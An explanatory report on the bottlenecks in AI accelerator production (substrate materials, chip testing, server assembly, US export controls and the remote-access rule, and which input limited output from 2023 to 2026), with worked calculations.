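Ajinomoto, the Japanese food company, makes the insulating film, known as ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film). It used its knowledge of amino-acid chemistry to develop the resin in the 1990s, and chipmakers began adopting the film in 1999. Industry estimates usually put its market share above 95 percent, which implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index above 9,000. Ajinomoto plans to raise capacity by about half by 2030.

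Nittobo, also Japanese, makes most of the low-expansion glass cloth in the core, with a share that analysts usually put at about 90 percent. The cloth keeps the substrate from shrinking much more than the silicon as the package cools after soldering. The difference in movement at a distance L from the centre is

d = (α(substrate) − α(silicon)) × L × ΔT

where α is the expansion per degree and ΔT is the change in temperature. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree. Suppose an ordinary substrate expands by 12 and one with better cloth by 6, and the package cools by 200 degrees. The corner of a square 5.5-reticle interposer is 49 mm from its centre. There the mismatch is about 91 micrometres with the ordinary substrate and 33 with the better one. For a 9.5-reticle interposer, it rises to 120 and 43. The solder bumps are typically only 130 to 150 micrometres apart, so an ordinary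 board would put them under severe strain.

These materials cost little compared with the accelerator, so a shortage is worse than a price rise. Nittobo raised its glass-fibre prices by 20 percent in August 2025. The Japanese company Resonac, which uses glass-fibre cloth to make the laminated boards for substrate cores, announced price increases of at least 30 percent from March 2026. In June 2026 World Journal reported that the prospects of Unimicron and Kinsus depended on whether the bottleneck in Japanese substrate materials eased.

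### Why materials expand more slowly

Packaging capacity grew quickly partly because TSMC could put it in existing buildings. It bought a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux in 2024 and planned to start small-scale production there by the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). It is also converting old fabs that used smaller wafers. According to Chen, packaging tools took seven to nine months or more to arrive in mid-2026. That is slow by past standards but much quicker than building a new fab.

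TSMC also had the money to expand quickly. Its 2026 capital budget includes $6 billion to $13 billion for packaging, testing and mask making. 聯合新聞網's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* cites an estimate that packaging's share of spending doubled to 20 percent in 2026. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, but by February 2026 analysts expected 140,000.

Nittobo has to commit to a large block of capacity at once when it expands, because a glass furnace runs continuously for years. The company melts glass in the furnace, draws it through tiny nozzles into fibres much thinner than a hair, then spins and weaves them into cloth. The special glass melts at a higher temperature than ordinary glass, and bubbles or broken fibres can ruin the cloth. Nittobo's main expansion, in Fukushima, was not due to add large volumes before 2027.

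Nittobo is also much smaller than TSMC and would suffer more if AI demand fell after it had built a furnace. Accelerator designers can share that risk, and Nvidia already helps fund packaging and substrate lines. But more funding does little to shorten the time it takes to build and stabilise a furnace.

Demand for the cloth can grow faster than the number of accelerators. If shipments double while the substrate area per accelerator rises by 73 percent, substrate makers need about 3.5 times as much cloth. Switching to EMIB would not avoid the need for the cloth, because EMIB removes the interposer but still needs a large substrate. Other glassmakers in Taiwan and China are developing low-expansion cloth, but the laminate maker, the substrate maker, the packager and the accelerator designer may each have to test it before it can replace Nittobo's.

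## Testing, server assembly and export licences

A packaged accelerator still has to pass its final tests and go into a server. If the buyer is Chinese, or the data centre is in one of several other countries, the seller also needs a licence from the US government.

### Wafer test, final test and burn-in

Chipmakers test at several points because a fault costs more the later they find it. In wafer test, the fine needles of a probe card touch the contacts on each die while the wafer is still whole. A tester sends in signals and compares the die's responses with the correct ones. In final test, the packaged accelerator sits in a socket while a tester checks its speed, power use and connections to the memory. Burn-in runs the chip hot and at raised voltage so that weak parts fail in the factory rather than a few weeks after delivery. In system-level test, the chip runs under conditions close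 to those in a data centre. King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese testing company, offers all four services, according to TVBS News.

Suppose 72 percent of the dies on a wafer are usable, as calculated earlier for an H100-sized die. If wafer test catches a share c of the bad ones, the share of bad dies among those that pass is

b = 0.28(1 − c) / (0.72 + 0.28(1 − c))

When testing catches 95 percent of defects, 1.9 percent of the dies that pass are still bad, and 3.8 percent of packages with two processor dies contain a bad one. Catching 99 percent of defects cuts the share of bad packages to 0.8 percent, but the more thorough test takes longer.

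Advantest's chief executive, Doug Lefever, told the Financial Times that Nvidia's Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper. Shilov writes in *Blackwell GPU reportedly takes 3X to 4X longer to test than Hopper* that testing takes longer because Blackwell has two processor dies where Hopper has one, runs hotter, and uses CoWoS-L packaging, which adds tests between assembly steps.

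### Advantest and Teradyne

The Japanese company Advantest estimates in its *Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026) Financial Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026) that it had 66 percent of the 2025 market for testers of processors and similar chips. Its share is higher still for high-performance computing. *The Chip Testing Bottleneck*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts the combined share of Advantest and its American rival Teradyne at about 90 percent. That would leave Teradyne with about 24 percent and put the concentration index at 4,900 or more, about the same as in a market split equally between two firms.

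Advantest's machines test chips for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, while Teradyne is strongest with Apple and other makers of phone and car chips. Switching between the two companies' machines is slow because engineers spend 6 to 18 months writing the test program for a chip, and the program works only on the tester they wrote it for.

The number of testers a product needs is

N = Q × t / (525,600 × u)

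where Q is the number of accelerators a year, t is the tester time for each in minutes, 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year, and u is the share of time the testers are in use. Fubon Research expects Nvidia to supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. Wing VC puts a Blackwell-class chip's time on the tester at more than 20 minutes, compared with 30 to 60 seconds for a phone processor. With testers in use 80 percent of the time, one 20-minute test for each of the 8.2 million would occupy 390 machines.

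If testing each Blackwell took 20 minutes, Nvidia would need about 390 testers, far fewer than the 5,000 a year that Advantest expects to be able to build by March 2027. The gap is partly because each Blackwell goes through dozens of tests on different tools, according to Lefever. If those tests took 200 minutes in total, Nvidia would need 3,900 testers. Advantest's machines also test server processors, networking chips and much else.

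Demand for testers can grow much faster than the number of accelerators. Fubon expects Nvidia's volume to rise to 12.4 million units in 2028, 51 percent more than in 2026. Suppose Rubin takes about twice as long to test as Blackwell, or seven times as long as Hopper. If every unit in 2028 took as long as Rubin, Nvidia would need about three times as many testers as it would to test its 2026 volume of Blackwells.

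Advantest expects the market for processor testers to reach $10.5 billion to $11.5 billion in 2026, according to its *Q1 FY2026 (Three months ended June 30th, 2026)* (2026). That would be 52 to 67 percent more than Wing VC's figure of $6.9 billion for 2025. Advantest seems able to keep up with this growth. Its capacity was 3,000 testers a year in July 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Advantest rises with the AI tide* (2026), and it plans to reach 10,000 a year by early 2029 at the latest. Testers also last for years, so the number in use grows even when annual output is flat.

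Advantest can still fall behind for a time. In 2024, orders linked to TSMC's packaging pushed Advantest's delivery times from the usual three or four months to more than six (Taipei Times, 2024). Customers often don't know how long a new chip will take to test until they have finished designing it and measured the first samples. Advantest now plans from 18-month forecasts instead of six-month ones and keeps some spare capacity. Its machines also contain a lot of DRAM, so the memory shortage could delay them. In October 2026 the company warned that demand for memory and other key components still exceeded supply (Advantest, *Earnings Forecast*, 2026).

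Nvidia also depends on a single company, KYEC, to run nearly all of its chip tests, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026 Nvidia paid KYEC $1.1 billion in advance for new American test lines, which should reach high-volume production in April 2027. Nvidia expects its total testing capacity to double between 2026 and 2027. Losing KYEC's plants would severely interrupt testing, but ASE and Amkor also test chips and could take over the work if they had enough suitable testers.

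### From package to rack

To assemble a server, machines solder the accelerators, general-purpose processors and power regulators onto a circuit board. Workers fit the board into a tray with metal cold plates, which carry heat into a liquid coolant. They slide the trays into a rack and connect them with switches, copper cables, power supplies and coolant pipes. Finally, they check for leaks and run the rack under load. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 accelerators and, in the Blackwell generation, draws about 120 kilowatts.

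Three Taiwanese companies, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, do much of the server assembly. Foxconn and Quanta are best known for complete racks, and Wistron for the boards inside them. Foxconn and Wistron are also building capacity in Texas for Nvidia's servers, according to *Поставщик Nvidia вложит до 1,4 млрд долларов в предприятие в США* (Воробьева, 2026). Assembly isn't a chokepoint, because several other companies can assemble the same designs and an assembly plant doesn't need a foundry's clean room or years of tuning. However, a badly designed rack can still delay a product.

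The larger risk is a missing part. If a rack needs 20 kinds of parts and each has a 98 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all 20 do is only 67 percent. At an assumed $40,000 per accelerator, a late pipe fitting would leave $2.9 million worth of accelerators idle.

Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, has slipped to 2028 because of a problem with one circuit board, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. The Decoder reported in *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* that Nvidia plans to make up for the delay by selling more Rubin accelerators in its existing racks. Customers will wait longer for the densest system, but the total number of accelerators shipped need not fall.

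### Lasers, circuit boards, power and cooling

Copper cables work well for carrying signals up to a metre or two. For longer distances, a laser turns the signal into light and sends it down a glass fibre. An accelerator without optical links can still work with others in its rack, but it can't join the large clusters that train leading models.

In 2026 Natarajan Ramachandran, a product marketing director at Broadcom, told reporters that lasers were scarce despite having several suppliers. He also called circuit boards an unexpected bottleneck, with manufacturers in Taiwan and China short of capacity. *Broadcom sounds the alarm* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that many customers are responding with three- to four-year supply agreements. Broadcom sells chips and lasers for optical links, so it gains if customers order early, but it also buys boards and has to wait for them.

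Laser capacity takes longer to add than assembly lines because laser makers have to grow thin crystal layers on wafers of special materials such as indium phosphide, and customers have to qualify each new laser. Optical engines, which convert between electrical and optical signals, also need lasers. Nvidia and the packaging company SPIL aim to increase capacity for these engines fifteenfold by mid-2027 and double it again by the end of 2028. The target is large partly because the engines are for a new kind of switch with the optics inside the package, so output starts from a low level.

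Circuit boards have many suppliers, but the thick, many-layered boards in AI servers are harder to make than ordinary ones. Power supplies, pumps and cold plates also come from many companies, which can add production lines within months if they can get the parts.

| Stage or part | Main suppliers | If one supplier failed | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Advantest, Teradyne | Rewriting test programs takes 6–18 months, and the rival would have to expand | Chokepoint |
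| Testing of Nvidia's chips | KYEC | Other test companies could take over with the same machines | Serious dependence, but replaceable |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | Another assembler could build the same design | Not a chokepoint |
| Lasers | Several | Others could expand after qualification | Shortage, probably lasting years |
| Circuit boards | Many in Taiwan and China | Others could expand after qualification | Temporary shortage |
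| Power and cooling parts | Many | Designers could switch to similar parts | Temporary shortage |

The shortage durations are estimates. Testers are the only chokepoint in the table. As with EUV machines, losing a tester supplier would limit growth before it reduced existing output.

### How American rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Export licences are like a supply chain stage with one supplier, because only the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can legally issue them. The Bureau can issue more without building a factory, and it can change the supply overnight.

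Most accelerators come from Taiwan, but US export controls cover them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American design software and on tools from companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. According to the National Law Review (2026), a covered chip remains subject to these controls after a foreign company builds it into a board or server.

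Foreign companies have reason to take US export licence rules seriously. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty for sending Huawei sensors and software without a licence. The products were worth $72 million and were made outside the United States.

The Bureau ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

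TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. US export rules multiply 1,979 by 8 to score the chip's total processing performance, which comes to about 15,800. The H200 has more memory but the same score, and the Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000.

### H200 sales to China and the 25 percent tariff

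In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. The Bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. Since 15 January 2026 it has considered them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets further conditions:

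- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The sale may not delay American customers' orders for any of the seller's advanced chips.
- Production for China may not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
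- An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips before export.

If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users, for example, it could send at most 300,000 to China. The foundry condition may be harder to meet. TSMC could not supply all the wafers and packaging its customers wanted in 2026, so almost any H200 for China used capacity that another customer could have used. Officials could reject most applications on that ground if they were strict, or they could accept that older production lines have few better uses. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes the shipments allowed by November as limited.

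The tariff took effect on the same day as the new licensing policy. It applies to imports of chips in two narrow performance bands:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | AMD MI325X |

Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the country for testing, and the importer pays the tariff when they arrive. The tariff on an H200 worth $30,000 would be $7,500. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects its fee through an import tariff.

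The tariff exempts chips for US data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses, according to Mondaq (2026). Blackwell and Rubin fall outside both of its bands. The tariff therefore adds little to the cost of building American data centres and is mainly a charge on sales to China.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell accelerators could legally rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The interim rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of that route. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rule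 also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of them.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With B200s it is about 330, or fewer than five racks. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres that work as one pool, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting the accelerators among them.

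Sellers must obtain information on how the data centre screens its customers. If the operator can't or won't provide enough, the Bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The control also applies after delivery, so an operator that later rents its chips to a Chinese company may need a licence. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, but Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes that this does not cover systems that generate new content.

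The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only pre-approved organisations can receive the chips without a licence. The Bureau had eased its controls on the Emirates in July.

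Foundries and packagers also face stricter duties. They already had to presume that certain advanced processors were restricted data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave them procedures for overcoming that presumption. The November rule removes two of these options for designers with ties to restricted countries or the five newly covered ones. Foundries and packagers must now check where each designer and its ultimate parent are based. They need a licence to ship a restricted chip to any destination for a designer that the Bureau has neither approved nor authorised.

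These checks guard against designers ordering chips for someone else. In 2024 investigators found a TSMC die inside a Huawei accelerator, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

### Arguments over the rule

Supporters argue that a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same companies can rent them. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman whose bill on remote access has passed the House, told Congress that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Rented computing is also easier to stop than smuggled hardware, because the operator can close an account at any time.

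Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would harm the United States. Foreign customers might turn to other suppliers if American chips came with lasting obligations. That risk is probably small while accelerators are scarce, since Nvidia can sell to someone else any chips a customer turns down, but it would grow if supply caught up with demand. A refused licence changes where accelerators go more than how many the industry makes.

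China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to protect Chinese interests. Singapore's government was studying the rule and talking to American officials about trusted access for its companies, according to Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*.

Holland & Knight point to the burden on companies with no link to China. Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorised", so those without existing approval face immediate disruption at foundries and packagers. Data centres also have to check who owns their customers, and a determined customer can hide behind several shell companies. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one large model on them, but it could use them to answer many users' questions.

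The rule's future also depends on diplomacy. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on one suspected smuggler to avoid a quarrel with China. In less than a year, Washington eased sales to China and the Emirates and then extended restrictions to rentals and to five more countries. A data centre takes longer than that to plan and build, so its owner cannot be sure which rules will apply when it opens.

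### Evidence of diversion

The best-known recent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. US officials suspect that it diverted some to China, which Megaspeed denies. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

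At an assumed $40,000 each, $4.8 billion would buy 120,000 accelerators, which is 160 times the number of H100s the new threshold allows. Megaspeed could have bought that many, but nobody has shown how many reached China. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from outside China, which was generally legal at the time.

Another case concerns servers from the American company Super Micro. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of them, containing Nvidia chips, to China. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with defrauding customers about where AI servers would end up, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. The same 2025 article notes a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia, but this is weak evidence of smuggling because companies such as Oracle were building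 large data centres there. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion, but Nvidia had an interest in avoiding tighter controls.

We cannot estimate total diversion by adding up these cases, because some of the hardware may have stayed where the seller sent it, and successful smugglers leave no court records. The cases do suggest that intermediaries could buy export-controlled hardware worth billions of dollars before officials intervened. The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, and senators have proposed requiring the Commerce Department to track chips more widely.

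Accelerators are much easier to smuggle than an EUV machine, which needs ASML's engineers to install it. An accelerator is small, valuable and useful as soon as someone puts it in a working server. Renting accelerators in an overseas data centre leaves more evidence than smuggling them, because the data centre stays in a known place and needs a steady supply of power. According to Reuters reporting cited by The Tech Portal, Chinese AI companies tried to secure overseas capacity before the November rule, which suggests they expected it to make renting harder.

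## Which stage limits the number of accelerators

An accelerator needs processor dies, HBM and packaging in set amounts, and extra memory can't replace a missing die. Economists call this a fixed-proportions model. If Sᵢ is the supply of an input and aᵢ is the amount that each accelerator uses, the largest number the industry can build is

N = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …, Sₙ/aₙ)

The input with the smallest ratio is the binding constraint.

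### A worked example

Suppose a year's supply of dies is enough for 1.4 million accelerators, HBM for 1.0 million and packaging for 0.9 million. The industry can build only 0.9 million, leaving dies for 500,000 more and HBM for 100,000 more.

If packagers then add 20 percent to their capacity, they can package 1.08 million accelerators. Output rises only to 1.0 million because HBM now runs out first, and capacity for 80,000 packages goes unused.

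The expansion also changes how much an extra unit of each input is worth. Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000 and costs $6,000 to make, including $800 for dies, $3,000 for HBM and $1,000 for packaging. Before the expansion, one more packaging slot lets a designer build one more accelerator. The other inputs cost $5,000, so the designer profits if the slot costs less than $25,000.

| Input for one more accelerator | Normal price | Most a designer would pay before the expansion | Most a designer would pay after it |
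|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | $800 | $0 | $0 |
| HBM | $3,000 | $0 | $27,000 |
| Packaging | $1,000 | $25,000 | $0 |

The prices are invented, and real premiums would be smaller because accelerators would sell for less if there were more of them. Still, a designer can have good reason to pay far more than usual for a cheap input, but only until another stage becomes the limit.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

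To find the constraint, Epoch AI estimated how much of each input the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used for their 2025 accelerators.

| Input | How Epoch AI estimated the supply | Supply | Four designers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced dies | TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, divided by estimated prices and scaled up to include other foundries | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
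| HBM | Micron's figures for total HBM sales | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' year-end capacity figures, with steady growth in between | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

The supply figures cover the months when manufacturers used each input. Based on Epoch AI's lags of 16 weeks for dies and 8 weeks for packaging, 2025 accelerators used dies from about September 2024 to August 2025 and memory from about November 2024 to November 2025.

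On the demand side, Epoch AI estimated sales of each accelerator from company filings and analysts' reports. It added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock, then used die sizes, memory capacities and yields to convert the total into wafers and memory.

Many of these numbers, such as wafer prices, yields and time lags, are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each one a range and a most likely value, then repeatedly drew a value for each and calculated the shares. Each published share is the median result, with a range that contains 90 percent of the results.

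The simulation can't correct an assumption that is wrong in every draw. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so the estimated number of accelerators depends on assumed prices and product mix. Designers and TSMC disclose few yields. Epoch AI also left out stocks held for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use.

A quarterly version followed in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the four designers' 2025 shares at about 87 percent of CoWoS, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of advanced dies. It counts dies when the foundry ships the finished wafers, about 10 weeks before the accelerator ships, because TSMC records the revenue then. The quarterly estimates for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million wafers, more than in the first version. The larger total alone would lower a share of 12 percent to about 10.5 percent.

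### Do the shares reveal the constraint?

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM were the main limits in 2025. The evidence is strongest for packaging, because Epoch AI compares its use with capacity. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83 and 86 percent as TSMC expanded capacity. The estimate for the first quarter of 2025 is one of the least certain, since many of the simulation's draws put demand above supply.

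Packaging was a small part of the cost in 2024. The four designers spent $22 billion on components that year, including $4 billion on CoWoS and $12 billion on HBM.

The HBM share is harder to interpret because Epoch AI compares purchases with total sales. Nearly all HBM goes into accelerators, so their designers would buy most of it even in a glut. The share also rose after American export controls cut off Chinese companies, which had stockpiled HBM in late 2024. Losing those buyers should have made HBM easier for the others to get. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, the four designers' share rose from 64 to 85 percent, but by Epoch AI's figures their purchases rose only about 15 percent, from $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion.

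By the end of 2025, the evidence of a shortage was stronger. The four designers bought 97 percent of a much larger HBM supply, worth about $10.9 billion in the quarter, and SK hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) adds that large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. Hoarding probably explains little of the increase, since Epoch AI's middle assumptions imply that Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of HBM as raw material in January 2026, roughly two weeks' use.

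Although accelerators used a low share of advanced dies, VectorShift's summary of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call describes both wafers and packaging as very tight, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that dies, CoWoS packaging and HBM have all been scarce since 2023. Epoch AI calls dies a "softer constraint" because accelerator designers could outbid phone and computer makers for existing wafers. They were already buying almost all of the CoWoS and HBM supply, so they had to wait for new capacity to get more.

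The data therefore suggest that packaging limited the number of accelerators in the winter of 2024–25 and, with less certainty, that HBM did in late 2025. They also suggest that making more dies alone would have added few accelerators in either period.

### N3 wafers in 2026

Dies became a tighter constraint in 2026, when most new accelerators moved to TSMC's N3 process. Phone and computer processors had not yet moved to N2 in large numbers, so they needed N3 at the same time as accelerators, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026).

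SemiAnalysis estimated in March that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Those figures can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 10 percent for 2025 because SemiAnalysis includes general-purpose processors and networking chips for AI servers as well as accelerators, and leaves out the N5 wafers that Blackwell uses.

As AI's share of N3 wafers grows, its buyers have less to gain from outbidding others. By taking everyone else's wafers, they could get two-thirds more at a 60 percent share, but only 16 percent more at 86 percent. Once AI has all the N3 wafers, accelerator designers can gain more only from one another or from new capacity.

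TSMC has been adding capacity. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, put N3 production at up to 175,000 wafers a month in June. That is about 31 percent more than Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, but still too little for AI customers.

### What a fall in phone sales would free

SemiAnalysis calculated that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 N3 wafers for 2026, TSMC could use those wafers (about 109,000) to make roughly 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7.

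The Rubin figure works out to only 6.4 GPUs per wafer. By the earlier yield calculation, a wafer holds about 45 usable dies of the H100's size, enough for 22 GPUs with two dies each. SemiAnalysis is probably including the other N3 chips in a Rubin system, such as its Vera processors and network switches.

As SemiAnalysis notes, the extra GPUs would also need memory and packaging. At 288 gigabytes each, 700,000 GPUs need 1.6 billion gigabits of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 25 percent fall in shipments of consumer devices such as phones and computers would also free 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM. HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as that DRAM, so the same wafers could make 7 to 9 billion gigabits of HBM, more than four times what the GPUs require.

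Accelerator designers may not get the memory freed by lower consumer shipments. SemiAnalysis expects those shipments to fall by only 10 to 15 percent and believes memory makers have already planned for this. Servers also need more ordinary DRAM, which had become about as profitable as HBM or more so.

Packaging would be another obstacle. Nine 5.5-reticle packages fit on a wafer, so if each of the 700,000 GPUs needed one, they would take nearly 80,000 CoWoS wafers. That is about 6 percent of the volume Goldman Sachs forecast for 2026, when TSMC already could not meet packaging demand. Unless outside packagers took on the work, many of the freed dies would have to wait.

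### How the constraint moved

| Period | Most likely constraint | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | Packaging | TrendForce dates the CoWoS shortage from 2023 |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging | Four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity |
| Late 2025 | HBM | Four designers bought 97% of supply, and suppliers were sold out |
| Early 2026 | N3 wafers | SemiAnalysis expected demand to use all N3 capacity and described packaging as easing |
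| Late 2026 | N3 wafers and memory, with packaging close behind | Suppliers and customers reported shortages of all three |

The dates are approximate, and the last two rows are the least certain. In January 2026, TSMC's managers named the company's wafer supply, ahead of electricity, as the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By July, TSMC's C.C. Wei described packaging as a limit on customers' growth. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply.

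Memory was scarce as well. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A buyer signs such contracts to prevent future shortages, so they are only indirect evidence of what limited production that autumn.

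The wafer shortage continued into December. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reported that Wei joked to customers at a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," and that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, promptly asked him for more.

### Where fixed proportions fail

Chip designers choose how much of each input an accelerator uses. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, and its successor, the B300, has 288. The memory for a million B200s is enough for 667,000 B300s. Yet the B300 made up 63 percent of Nvidia's accelerator sales by the last quarter of 2025, when HBM supply was at its tightest. Nvidia evidently preferred making fewer, more capable accelerators to making as many as possible.

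A designer can also put less memory on each accelerator. In the worked example, a 10 percent cut would make the HBM supply enough for 1.11 million units instead of 1.0 million. Packaging would then be the limit again, at 1.08 million. Output would rise by 8 percent with the same HBM supply, although each accelerator would hold a smaller model or serve fewer users.

Designers can also shift production between processes. A shortage of N3 wafers limits Rubin before it limits Blackwell, which uses the N5 family. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. Nvidia can change its mix of existing products fairly quickly, but moving a design to a new process takes much longer. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC now works with customers at least two to three years in advance.

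A factory at full capacity can still raise its output somewhat. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100 percent of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some process steps to other fabs.

Accelerator shipments can differ from production in a given year because companies hold stocks. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers who could not yet receive them. These accelerators had already used dies, HBM and packaging but had added nothing to sales. Nvidia could later ship them without any new capacity, so a year's shipments can exceed what that year's supply of the scarcest input would allow.

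The model is therefore more reliable over a few quarters than over several years. In the short run, designs are fixed and stocks of parts are small, so the scarcest input largely determines output. Given more time, designers use less of the scarce input, switch products or pay for new capacity.

### Why one shortage follows another

Some stages take longer to expand than others. Suppose packaging, HBM and die capacity start at different levels, and in year 1 every supplier decides to build enough capacity for 4 million accelerators a year. Packaging takes one year to expand, HBM two and dies three. The table gives each capacity in millions of accelerators a year.

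| Year | Packaging | HBM | Dies | Accelerators built | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Packaging |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | HBM |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Dies |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | None, if demand is 4 million |

The figures are invented, but the order of the shortages matches what happened between 2024 and 2026. Packaging capacity grew quickly in existing buildings, while new memory factories and fabs take years to build. In the example, the shortages follow one another because the stages finish expanding at different times, even though no supplier misjudges demand or reacts late.

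More than half of the new packaging capacity is idle in year 2. A packager who expected this would expand only to 1.5 million in year 2 and 2.5 million in year 3. SemiAnalysis says TSMC plans in much the same way, and sees no point in TSMC overinvesting in CoWoS without the N3 wafers to supply it.

This planning avoids waste but makes the constraint harder to identify. If packaging capacity always matches the supply of dies, both stages run full and customers complain about both, though expanding either alone would not increase accelerator output. This may explain why reports from 2026 disagree about whether wafers or packaging limited output first. TSMC controls both stages and can match them, but it can't do the same for memory, substrates or glass cloth.

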